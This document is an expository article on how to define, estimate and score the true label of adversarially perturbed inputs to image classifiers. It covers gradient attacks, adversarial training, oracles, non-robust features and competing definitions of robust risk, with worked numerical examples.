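# The True Label of an Adversarially Perturbed Input: Defining It, Estimating It and Using It

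## Why a small change to an input can put its label in doubt

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning classifier, chosen so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. Researchers use such changes to test how reliable a classifier is and to train better ones. Both uses need a correct label for the changed input, and the standard practice is to reuse the original input's label. If people labelled a photograph "horse", the changed photograph is labelled "horse" too. This was rarely a problem for the faint changes that researchers first studied. Many changes used today are larger, and some alter the photograph enough that people no longer call it a horse.

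### Classifiers, perturbations and attacks

A classifier is a function f that maps an input x to one of a fixed list of classes. For an image, x is a list of pixel values. This research often uses two datasets, MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 784 grey pixels each, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck. Each example is a pair (x, y), where y is the label of x. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which grows as the classifier gives less probability to y.

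A perturbation δ turns an input x into the perturbed input x' = x + δ. The radius ε limits the size of δ under some norm, so that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets each pixel change independently by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the network output a chosen wrong class. In one set of photographs, the network classified every altered image as "ostrich". The search succeeded for every network and every sample they studied, and people could hardly tell the altered images from the originals.

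That search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which a slight change to each pixel raises the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by ε in that direction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a stronger version called projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps. It can start from a random point within ε of the original image, and after each step it moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit.

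Both attacks search for inputs with a high loss on y, the label of the original. A classifier that has learned a good deal about horses will have a high loss for "horse" on pictures that look like something else, so the attacks tend to find such pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Gaziv and colleagues that fit this account. In those experiments, attacking a network that had already had robust training produced images that fooled people more easily.

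### Where the inherited label enters

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues gave the objective its usual form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the permitted input with the highest loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the inputs the attack finds. Each training pair replaces x with x + δ but keeps the label y, although nobody has looked at x + δ and labelled it. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this when they compared adversarial training to a learner that requests labels on new points, with the human labeller replaced by "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

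The definition has not changed since. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, define the attack as a search within ε for the highest loss, measured against the label of the unperturbed input, and adversarial training as minimising that loss. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, start their proofs from the same formula. The copying of the label is easiest to see in the notation of *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), where the loss takes an input with the subscript "adv" and a label with the subscript "ori", for original.

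Testing follows the same convention. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the classifier still outputs y after the attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) spells out that y in the usual error formula is "the true label associated with the starting point". Most published figures come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and appear on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on 98 of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and on 30 models at 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The best CIFAR-10 model of Bartoldson and colleagues correctly labels 93.68% of unmodified test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. Some of the remaining 26% are plain model errors,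 but for others the inherited label is itself open to question.

### The label-preservation assumption

Copying y is correct under one condition. Write O for the oracle, meaning whatever settles the true label of any input, such as a panel of people or a mathematical rule. The label-preservation assumption is then

$$O(x') = O(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

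*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes a small perturbation leaves the input's true label unchanged. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) finds that most practical work on robustness in computer vision makes the same assumption.

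The idea that small changes preserve an image's label began as something close to common sense. Szegedy and colleagues expected a good network to withstand small perturbations because "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". A few pages later, they said more carefully that imperceptibly tiny changes do not *normally* change the class. Goodfellow and colleagues supplied an argument based on the precision of digital images. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If two inputs differ by less than that, the camera or the file would have discarded the difference, so a classifier should not treat them differently where the classes are well separated. Their best-known demonstration used ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in the image encoding.

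The same paper's argument from sensor precision does not cover its MNIST experiments, which used ε = 0.25, far above the precision of any sensor. The paper justifies this choice on the grounds that the pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. Their ability to read the digits at this radius does not guarantee that labels stay the same at a larger radius or under a different norm. Tramèr and colleagues show an MNIST 3 that becomes a 5 when only 20 pixels change.

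In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues remarked that the perturbations in recent work were usually large enough to perceive. A visible perturbation may still leave the class unchanged, but we can no longer justify keeping the label by saying that people can't see the change. The perturbation's norm is a poor substitute for that justification. Tramèr and colleagues replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then separately add random noise to the original photograph. Both changes have the same ℓ2 size, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the pixel values of the original and the changed image.

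One solution is to design the problem so that the perturbation cannot change the true label. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), the label is given by a known formula that depends on a single direction in the input space, and the adversary can change the input only at right angles to that direction. This approach can't be used for photographs, because no such formula is known for their labels.

### An example on the number line

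A simpler example shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose the oracle assigns class 1 to numbers above zero and class 0 to numbers below it. The original input is 0.5, so its label is 1. With a radius of 1, the permitted inputs range from −0.5 to 1.5, and a quarter of that range is below zero, in class 0.

Suppose a classifier reproduces the rule perfectly. When the attack moves the input from 0.5 to −0.5, the classifier outputs 0, and the evaluation records an error because the inherited label is 1. To avoid the error, the classifier would have to output 1 everywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, which would make it wrong about every number between −0.5 and zero.

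If the test set also contains −0.5, with its correct label 0, the standard objective requires the output 0 on every permitted input from −1.5 to 0.5. This contradicts the requirement for the first test input between −0.5 and 0.5. The perfect classifier fails on both test inputs, so its robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that has learned nothing and outputs 1 for every number scores 50%, because it gives the required output on all the permitted inputs for the first test input.

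There is a case for outputting 0 at −0.5, because a classifier receives the number with no record of where it came from. The same −0.5 can arrive unperturbed, and then 0 is plainly right. Since the classifier gives one output per input, anyone who wants 1 for the perturbed input must accept 1 for the unperturbed one as well. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar pair of neighbouring points with opposite labels to argue that a perturbation that changes the true label should not count as adversarial, and that a classifier should not be penalised for following the change. It also argues that the standard definition creates the illusion of a conflict between accuracy and robustness. There is also a case for 1 when the question is about the original input, as when an investigator wants to know what an image showed before someone tampered with it. *Adversarial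 Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares definitions of error that differ on exactly such points.

Whether a small change can alter the true label depends on the radius and the starting point. With a radius of 0.25 and a start at 0.5, the permitted inputs run from 0.25 to 0.75, all in class 1. With a radius of 1 and a start at 3, they run from 2 to 4, also all in class 1. So the assumption that the label stays the same can hold for one input in a dataset and fail for the next, whichever model is under attack. Suggala and colleagues prove that the standard definition is harmless if there is zero probability of drawing an input that lies within ε of an input from another class. In that case, training on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial error still leads to the Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable class for every input.

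Where the condition fails, the damage may still be modest. For two-class problems, with mild conditions on the data and a sufficiently flexible family of classifiers, Morris and colleagues prove that adversarial training shifts the boundary between the classes by a distance of order √ε at most, and of order ε if the true boundary is smooth. The shift is therefore small when the radius ε is small, but an input between the true and shifted boundaries still carries the wrong label.

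### Unchanged, changed and ambiguous inputs

On the number line, every input except zero has a definite class. The classes of photographs are less clear-cut, and a perturbed photograph can end up in any of three situations.

A small change to an image may leave its class unchanged, in which case the label inherited from the original image is correct and a model that outputs a different one is making a mistake. The change may instead turn the image into a clear picture of something else, so that the inherited label is wrong and a different one is right. Or it may make the image ambiguous, so that people disagree about what it shows or see no clear object, and no single class is correct. Tramèr and colleagues allow their oracle to assign a "garbage class" to inputs that nobody can label. The alternative is to give the input a label distribution, which assigns a probability to each class.

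Bartoldson and colleagues found all three among the images that defeated their best model. AutoAttack had fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each of these and marked their confidence as high or low. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. They called 39% of the invalid images deceptive, meaning that the model and a majority of the people chose the same wrong label. Others were ambiguous, with no clear object in them. One published example was an image of a horse that people no longer labelled as a horse after the attack.

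The few labellers were the researchers themselves, and another panel could split the images into valid and invalid differently. Some of the images were probably hard to begin with, but every labeller did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, so the perturbation accounts for much of the difficulty. The count covers only images that fooled one very robust model at one radius, and a weaker model might well yield a different share.

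A perturbation can also make an image less clear without making it fully ambiguous. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that even this creates a mismatch between the image and its label, because the copied label is as certain as before. Vilucchio and colleagues are stricter still, calling an attack consistent only if the score that determines the true label stays exactly the same. An attack that moves an input toward the boundary therefore fails their test even if the input doesn't reach it.

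### What a practitioner has to decide

Anyone who labels perturbed inputs, trains on them or scores a model on them has to make a series of choices, and the early choices limit the later ones.

1. Decide what the attacker may change. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film it off a television, an enormous change by any norm, but the result must still be the match or nobody will watch. In that setting the attacker's own purpose preserves the content. A limit on pixel changes offers no such assurance.
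2. Name the oracle, whether a panel of people, a rule or some measured fact about the world.
3. Choose the label against which to score a prediction on x': the true label of x or that of x' itself.
4. Settle whether one class per input is enough or whether ambiguous inputs need probabilities.
5. Check whether any permitted perturbation changes the oracle's class or blurs it. If none does, the inherited labels are correct and the remaining choices fall away.
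6. If some do, obtain new labels. People can label a fixed test set. Adversarial training produces fresh perturbed inputs at every step, far too many for a panel, so there the labels have to come from a model, and with them the assumptions that make the model's answers believable.
7. Pick the labels to train on, which may be the inherited ones, the new ones or a blend.
8. Decide how to report the result when some of the test labels have changed, and state the radius and the oracle next to the score.

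## Deciding whose answer counts as the true label

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a horse until everyone who looks at it calls it a deer. The true label is still "horse" if labels record what stood in front of the camera, but it is now "deer" if they record what the picture looks like. Datasets seldom specify which they record, because the two almost always agree for unaltered photographs, but anyone labelling perturbed inputs has to choose between them.

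### Five kinds of oracle

For images, the usual oracle is a panel of people, who can label any picture, including one that no camera produced. Their answer depends on who sits on the panel and how much agreement the organisers require. Tramèr and colleagues counted a perturbed digit as changed only if more than 70% of their labellers agreed on a digit other than the original.

The Bayes classifier is a natural standard for accuracy, since no classifier makes fewer errors on the distribution that produced the data. But nobody knows the Bayes classifier for photographs, and it may not have a definite answer on perturbed inputs.

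A mathematical rule fixed in advance, such as the formula in *The Fourth Quadrant*, gives every input, perturbed or not, an exact label, but photographs have no such rule.

A reference classifier is any fixed function whose answers are taken as the true labels. Suggala and colleagues define adversarial perturbations relative to one, and give human vision as their example. A trained network could also fill the role and would label millions of inputs with little effort, but its mistakes would count as correct. Suggala and colleagues note another problem when the reference differs from the Bayes classifier. In their training objective, the term for ordinary error then pulls the model toward the Bayes classifier while the term for adversarial error pulls it toward the reference, so the result depends on the weight between them. The reference must also be a different model from the one under test,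 because a model always agrees with itself and no attack on it could succeed.

The last candidate is the fact about the input's source: what the camera photographed, what a biopsy showed, or whether a program does harm when it runs. Someone has to establish this fact by means other than looking at the input, and doing so is often expensive.

### Labelling by origin and labelling by appearance

A panel, a Bayes classifier, a rule and a reference classifier all assign a label using only the input, whereas a label by origin depends on the source the input was made from. An altered photograph of a horse and an untouched photograph of a deer could in principle match pixel for pixel, and their labels by origin would still be "horse" and "deer".

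Labelling photographs by origin means that the label-preservation assumption cannot fail, so a perturbed photograph's inherited label is correct if the original label was. The drawback is that no classifier can get every label right, because it receives only the pixels.

*The Fourth Quadrant* shows the difference between the two views with a numerical model of noisy sensors. A physical quantity Y has variance 1, and each of m sensors reports Y plus independent noise of variance σ². The average reading, suitably scaled, is the label by appearance, and Y itself is the label by origin. Even the best possible estimate of Y from the readings has a mean squared error of σ²/(m + σ²), which is 0.2 for 100 sensors with a noise variance of 25. If an attacker adds 1 to every reading, the average rises by 1, which changes the label by appearance but not Y. Someone who has only the readings cannot distinguish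 this attack from an ordinary case in which Y was higher.

Which view fits a task depends on what the user will act on. A doctor treats the patient, who still has a tumour after someone edits it out of the scan. "Healthy" is then a dangerous answer, even if every radiologist who saw the edited scan would give it. Labelling by origin suits this task, with a biopsy as the oracle where one exists. However, labels that come from radiologists reading the scans record appearance. If the edit has removed every trace of the tumour, better training will not help the classifier find it, so the hospital needs to prevent such errors by protecting its files.

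A malware label describes the program file itself, not something the file records, so altering the file can change its true label. Suppose an attacker alters a malicious file until a detector passes it. If the program still steals passwords when it runs, it is still malicious, however harmless the file looks. If the changes broke the program or removed the harmful part, the true label has changed and the detector was right to pass it. So neither the inherited label nor the file's appearance is reliable. The best check is to run the altered program in isolation, although that can miss harm that occurs only on a certain date or machine.

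When a machine reads cheques, the true label of a digit should be what it looks like on the paper, because the machine should report what a clerk would read there. If a forger has turned a 3 into a 5, the right output is 5. The bank also wants to know that the customer wrote 3, but that is a question about forgery, and the amount written out in words is better evidence for it. If the attacker altered only the scanned image, the right output is 3, because the paper still shows a 3.

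### Why the data distribution cannot settle the matter

It would be convenient to let the data decide. The dataset comes from some joint distribution of inputs and labels, and the probability of class k for a perturbed input x' would be

$$P(Y = k \mid X = x') = \frac{P(X = x',\, Y = k)}{P(X = x')}$$

If x' never occurs under that distribution, both the numerator and the denominator are zero and the formula is undefined. For continuous inputs, the same problem arises wherever the probability density is zero.

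Tramèr and colleagues expect that people can label more inputs than can occur in a dataset, because datasets are often cleaned-up selections of natural inputs and adversarial examples might never arise naturally. People may agree completely on the label of a picture that has probability zero under the dataset's distribution.

The Bayes classifier has the same gap. Suppose that class 0 occupies the numbers from −2 to −1, class 1 occupies those from 1 to 2, and no data fall anywhere else. A classifier that switches from 0 to 1 at −0.9 and one that switches at 0.9 both make no errors on this distribution, so both are Bayes classifiers. If an attacker with a radius of 1 moves the input 1.2 to 0.2, the first classifier outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Choosing class 1 because 0.2 lies nearer to it is sensible, but it requires an assumption about distance that does not come from the data.

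Suggala and colleagues therefore require a Bayes classifier to be right only where data can occur, and note that more than one classifier may qualify. They prove that if the Bayes classifier were unique, standard training would be enough to produce a classifier that is robust by their definition, which excludes perturbations that change the reference's label.

Someone therefore has to extend the probabilities to perturbed inputs. One way is to include the attacker in the distribution. Suppose an image arises from a real deer once in a billion photographs and from an altered horse three times in a billion. The probability of "horse" given that image is then 75%. This probability is well defined, but it is a label by origin, and it changes whenever attackers change their methods. The alternative is to ask an oracle that can answer for any input.

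### An oracle with a class for unlabelable inputs

Tramèr and colleagues take the second course. Their oracle is a function on all inputs with d numerical values:

$$O : \mathbb{R}^d \to \{1, \dots, C\} \cup \{\bot\}$$

The numbers 1 to C are the ordinary classes, and ⊥ is the garbage class. For every pair (x, y) in the dataset, the oracle's label for x is y. For any other input, its label is the one people would give if shown the input, so it depends on the input's appearance.

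The extra class matters because a perturbation can destroy a digit without producing another one. Tramèr and colleagues count a perturbation as class-changing only if the oracle's new answer is neither y nor ⊥, so smearing a 3 into a grey blot does not qualify. They also require a robust classifier to agree with the oracle only on inputs that have an ordinary class, so it may give any answer for the blot. Under the usual robust accuracy, by contrast, any answer other than "3" for the blot is an error.

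In practice, the 70% threshold blurs the distinction between an image that can be read in two ways and one that can't be read at all. If six out of ten labellers see a 5 and four see a 3, the perturbation does not count as class-changing, and it also would not count if all ten saw only a blot. A single extra class cannot express this difference, but a label distribution can at least record the six-to-four split.

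### Labels that only a model can read

All of this assumes that when people see no change in a picture, nothing relevant to its class has changed. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a reason to doubt it. They proposed that image datasets contain patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people. For two classes coded as y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f, a function from inputs to numbers, useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

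$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the robustness condition is called non-robust. It helps the classifier on clean images, but an attacker can alter it to make the classifier predict the wrong label.

To test the idea, they trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and picked a target class for each training image. They then altered each image with 100 steps of projected gradient descent, within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, to make the network output the target. They labelled each altered image with its target class, so a picture of a horse might be labelled "ship". To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network only on these pairs and tested it on unmodified images with their ordinary labels.

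When the targets were random, the new network classified 63.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, with a radius of 3, accuracy was 87.9%.

A stricter version always used the next class in the list as the target, so every horse was labeled "ship". A network that learned from the visible content would call clean horses ships and score close to zero. The network trained on the altered images scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet classes, and only 16.2% of its CIFAR-10 answers matched the shifted labels. When Ilyas and colleagues instead made the altered images by attacking an adversarially trained network, 5.8% of the answers were correct and 65.5% matched the shifted labels.

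The basic result has held up, though its meaning is more contested. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and obtained 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

The attack may add faint traces of the target class that people could in principle see. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on robust features only, and it reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets. Such traces may well explain some of the accuracy in the random-target version. The fixed-target version is better evidence because the classifier reached only 6.81% there, which is below guessing.

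*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some attacks carry no readable pattern. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that made one network output the target class while ten other networks kept the original class. Under an ℓ2 limit, these perturbations made a freshly trained network output the target only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary ones. A new network trained on them with fixed targets got 2.8% of clean images right, and 70.8% of its answers matched the shifted labels. Such a perturbation exploits a quirk of one network and contains nothing useful about the target class. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this by claiming only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples.

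Both kinds of perturbation occur in ordinary attacks, in proportions that depend on the radius. Crawford and colleagues measured how far each successful attack on a standard CIFAR-10 network also shifted the outputs of four other networks. At an ℓ∞ radius of 3/255, about 40% of the attacks shifted them by less than a tenth of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. At 8/255 only 0.2% did, so nearly all the perturbations contained something other networks responded to. When the attacked network was adversarially trained, 36.6% of the attacks at 8/255 fell below the same threshold.

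Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. He argued that a model's answers pass on what it has learned even when they are all wrong. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this is also learning from features, and that Wallace's account cannot explain why a new network learned so little from Nakkiran's images, whose labels also matched a model's answers.

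The patterns may also be useful only for one kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a related CIFAR-10 dataset of non-robust features and trained networks on it in four ways, three of which learn from images without labels. In the worst case, the networks kept 31% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, while networks trained on robust features kept 79%. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a different mechanism, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and an attack can activate one by slightly changing many others. Training on the attacked images would then transfer to clean ones because the attack activates combinations of useful features. Their experiments support a link between overlap and vulnerability but did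 not test this explanation of the transfer.

None of this makes "ship" the true label of the altered horse. The pattern predicted ships in the original data because it tended to occur in photographs of ships, but here an attacker added it. The label is "horse" both by origin and by appearance to people. An oracle would answer "ship" only if it relied on the same patterns, as a standard network would, which is a strong reason not to use such a network as the reference classifier. The target labels can still be useful for training, as the experiment shows, without being true of the image.

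The medical case is harder, because the truth may depend on something no person can see. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five medical datasets. To a specialist, the altered images would look unchanged but mislabelled. Balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, was 59.24% on tissue images (11% for guessing) and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (50% for guessing). Adversarial training, which discourages the use of nonrobust features, lowered accuracy on clean tissue images from 88.55% to 76.08% but raised accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar damage from 24.89% to 45.78%.

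A pattern that radiologists cannot see on an unaltered scan may be real evidence about the patient, so a panel of radiologists would be the wrong judge of it. If an attacker added the same pattern, it would be evidence only of what the attacker did, and the biopsy result would not change.

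## Choosing which label a prediction is scored against

An evaluator can score a prediction f(x') on a perturbed input x' against the true label O(x) of the original input, the true label O(x') of the perturbed input, or the model's prediction f(x) on the original. The choice matters only when these three differ, but it can then cause a perfect model to be marked wrong on most of its inputs. For now, we assume that every input has exactly one correct class, so each prediction is either right or wrong.

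### Three risks and when they coincide

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare with f(x'). Each definition yields a risk, which is the probability that a randomly drawn input x has at least one permitted perturbation that counts as an error:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Prediction-change risk} &= \Pr_x\big[\exists\, x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) : f(x') \ne f(x)\big] \\
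\text{Corrupted-instance risk} &= \Pr_x\big[\exists\, x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) : f(x') \ne O(x)\big] \\
\text{Error-region risk} &= \Pr_x\big[\exists\, x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) : f(x') \ne O(x')\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

B_ε(x), the ball around x, is the set of inputs within distance ε of x. The error region is the set of inputs on which the model and the oracle disagree, and an attacker succeeds by pushing x into it. The corrupted-instance setting is a different task, in which the model receives a damaged copy of x and has to recover the label of the original. The usual robust accuracy estimates one minus the corrupted-instance risk. This estimate tends to be too high because an attack can miss errors.

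Two conditions together make the three risks equal. The first is initial correctness, meaning that f(x) = O(x) on the original inputs. The second is the label-preservation assumption, which the paper calls truth proximity. Initial correctness alone makes prediction-change risk equal to corrupted-instance risk, and truth proximity alone makes corrupted-instance risk equal to error-region risk.

Neither condition holds perfectly in practice, and *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) shows how much small violations can matter. Suppose a model classifies a share a of the original inputs correctly, and a perturbation method changes the model's prediction on a share s of the inputs and the true class on a share c. The model's accuracy on the perturbed inputs, scored against their own true labels, is then at least a − s − c. With 95% original accuracy, 20% changed predictions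 and 3% changed classes, it is at least 72%. The actual accuracy may be higher, because some changed predictions may match the new true class.

Learning theorists use other names for the same quantities. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls error-region risk "exact-in-the-ball", because the model must match the truth exactly throughout the ball around x. It calls corrupted-instance risk "constant-in-the-ball", because the model must give the single answer O(x) throughout the ball. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) uses "true label loss" for the error-region definition and "stability loss" for the corrupted-instance one. The name "stability loss" can mislead, because this definition also requires the answer on x to be correct, which the prediction-change definition does not.

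### A two-bit example

The smallest useful example has two-bit inputs, with 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally likely. The true class is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The attacker may flip one bit. The model reproduces the rule perfectly.

The model's error-region risk is 0 because it is right on every input the attacker can produce. Its prediction-change risk is 3/4 because one flip can change its answer on every input except 00. Flipping either bit of 11 changes the answer from 1 to 0, and flipping the zero in 01 or 10 produces 11, which changes the answer from 0 to 1. Flipping either bit of 00 produces 01 or 10, which are both still in class 0. The corrupted-instance risk is also 3/4, because the model's answer on each original input equals the true label.

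A model that ignores its input and always outputs 0 gets very different results:

| Model | Ordinary error | Prediction-change risk | Corrupted-instance risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The constant model never changes its prediction, and its only corrupted-instance error is on 11, which it gets wrong even before any attack. Its error-region risk is high because 01, 10 and 11 all lie within one flip of 11. As on the number line, scoring against the original label ranks the constant model above the perfect one, while error-region risk correctly ranks the perfect model higher.

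The same happens with more than two bits. Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), proves that always answering 0 has a lower corrupted-instance risk than the true rule for every rule of the form "these k bits are all 1", when inputs are uniformly random and the attacker flips one bit. The true rule has a risk of (k + 1)/2^k, and the constant 0 has a risk of 1/2^k. For ten bits, that is about 1.1% against 0.1%, so the absolute gap shrinks as inputs near the boundary become rarer. At the other extreme, if the true rule outputs 1 when the number of ones is odd, flipping any bit changes the true class, so the true rule has a corrupted-instance risk of 1, while a constant model has a risk of 1/2.

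### What happens to models learned from data

A monotone conjunction is a rule that outputs 1 exactly when every bit on some list is 1. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* uses these rules to measure how much the definitions diverge for models learned from examples. It compares robustness under each definition, meaning the average number of bits an attacker must flip to cause an error.

The experiments used random inputs of 100 bits and true rules of between 1 and 100 bits, with 500 runs for each rule length. One of the learning algorithms, FIND-S, starts with all 100 bits on its list and removes a bit only when that bit is 0 in a training example of class 1. Each run gave it 7,232 examples, enough to guarantee an ordinary error below 1% with 95% probability.

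When the true rule has 20 bits, only about one random input in a million belongs to class 1. The training set almost never contains such an input, so FIND-S removes nothing and its model outputs 1 only if all 100 bits are 1. The model is still almost perfectly accurate on random inputs because the right answer is nearly always 0.

An attacker has to turn on every bit that is 0 to change this model's prediction, so prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness are both about 50 flips. The attacker can make the model wrong with only about 10 flips, by turning on the zeros among the 20 bits that determine the true class. The true class is then 1, but the model still outputs 0. Error-region robustness is therefore about a fifth of the other two values, and the whole difference arises because the model's prediction stays the same when the true class changes.

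The discrepancy is reversed for short rules. FIND-S always recovered rules of up to 8 bits exactly, and no number of flips can make an exact model wrong, so its error-region robustness is infinite. Its prediction-change robustness is only about 4 flips for an 8-bit rule, according to the paper's formula, h/2 + 2^(−h) for a model that uses h bits.

The second algorithm, the swapping algorithm, keeps at most 8 bits on its list. For true rules of 20 bits or more, all three measures nearly coincided. Its model depends on fewer bits than the true rule, so an attacker can switch the model's answer to 1 by flipping about 4 bits while the true class usually stays 0, which is an error under all of the definitions. The choice of definition mattered most for a model that was less sensitive than the true rule, and a training method that suppresses sensitivity may well produce such models.

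### Counting only perturbations that keep the class

Suggala and colleagues take another approach and restrict the attacker. Under their definition, a permitted perturbation is adversarial only if the model was right on the original, the oracle gives x and x' the same class, and the model gives x' a different one:

$$f(x) = O(x), \qquad O(x') = O(x), \qquad f(x') \ne O(x)$$

The adversarial risk R_adv(f) is the share of inputs for which such a perturbation exists. It excludes inputs that the model already misclassifies, which count toward the ordinary error R(f).

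Their main theorem concerns a classifier that minimises the weighted sum R(f) + λR_adv(f), where λ ≥ 0 sets the weight on robustness. If the oracle is a Bayes classifier, every minimiser of this sum is also a Bayes classifier, whatever the value of λ, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict. A Bayes classifier has the lowest possible ordinary error. If it is also the oracle, its adversarial risk is zero, because it gives x and x' the same class whenever the oracle does. It therefore minimises both terms, and any other minimiser of the sum must have the same ordinary error.

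The argument breaks down if the attacker may also change the class, because the Bayes classifier can then have a positive risk of its own. Under the usual definition, the result holds only if inputs keep their distance from other classes, as described earlier. Formally, some Bayes classifier η must satisfy the margin condition:

$$\Pr_x\big[\exists\, x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) : \eta(x') \ne \eta(x)\big] = 0$$

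Suggala and colleagues also prove that the condition is necessary. If no Bayes classifier satisfies it, then for every large enough λ the minimiser is not a Bayes classifier, so greater robustness comes with lower accuracy.

Suggala and colleagues demonstrated the threshold in a simulation. They drew points uniformly from two squares separated by a gap of width 2. Points in the right-hand square had class 1 with probability 0.7, and points in the left-hand square with probability 0.3, so no classifier can have an error below 0.3. A boundary down the middle of the gap is at distance 1 from both squares. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 points with the usual definition of adversarial risk. The ordinary error stayed at 0.3 for every perturbation radius up to 1, but could exceed 0.3 when the radius was greater than 1 and λ was large.

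Whether photographs satisfy the condition depends on the smallest perturbation that changes each image's class. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study by Sharif and colleagues which suggests that CIFAR-10 fails the condition at ℓ∞ radii above 0.1, but they leave smaller radii open. Bartoldson and colleagues' labellers and model agreed on the same new class for some images, which suggests that the condition also fails for some images at a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03.

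The theorem concerns the best of all possible classifiers, which no training method finds with limited data, so it does not guarantee anything about trained networks. Suggala and colleagues construct a linear classifier whose ordinary error is within two percentage points of the optimum but whose adversarial risk is above 95%. It gives a tiny weight to each of many irrelevant features, so an attacker can change the prediction without changing the true class by shifting them all slightly. A drop in accuracy after adversarial training can therefore have causes other than the definition of risk.

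### When the class has changed

Take a photograph of a horse that the model labels correctly, and a permitted perturbation that turns it into a clear picture of a deer. The definitions judge the model's answer on the altered picture as follows:

| Definition | Model still says "horse" | Model says "deer" | Model says "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change | No error | Error | Error |
| Corrupted-instance | No error | Error | Error |
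| Error-region | Error | No error | Error |
| Suggala and colleagues | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

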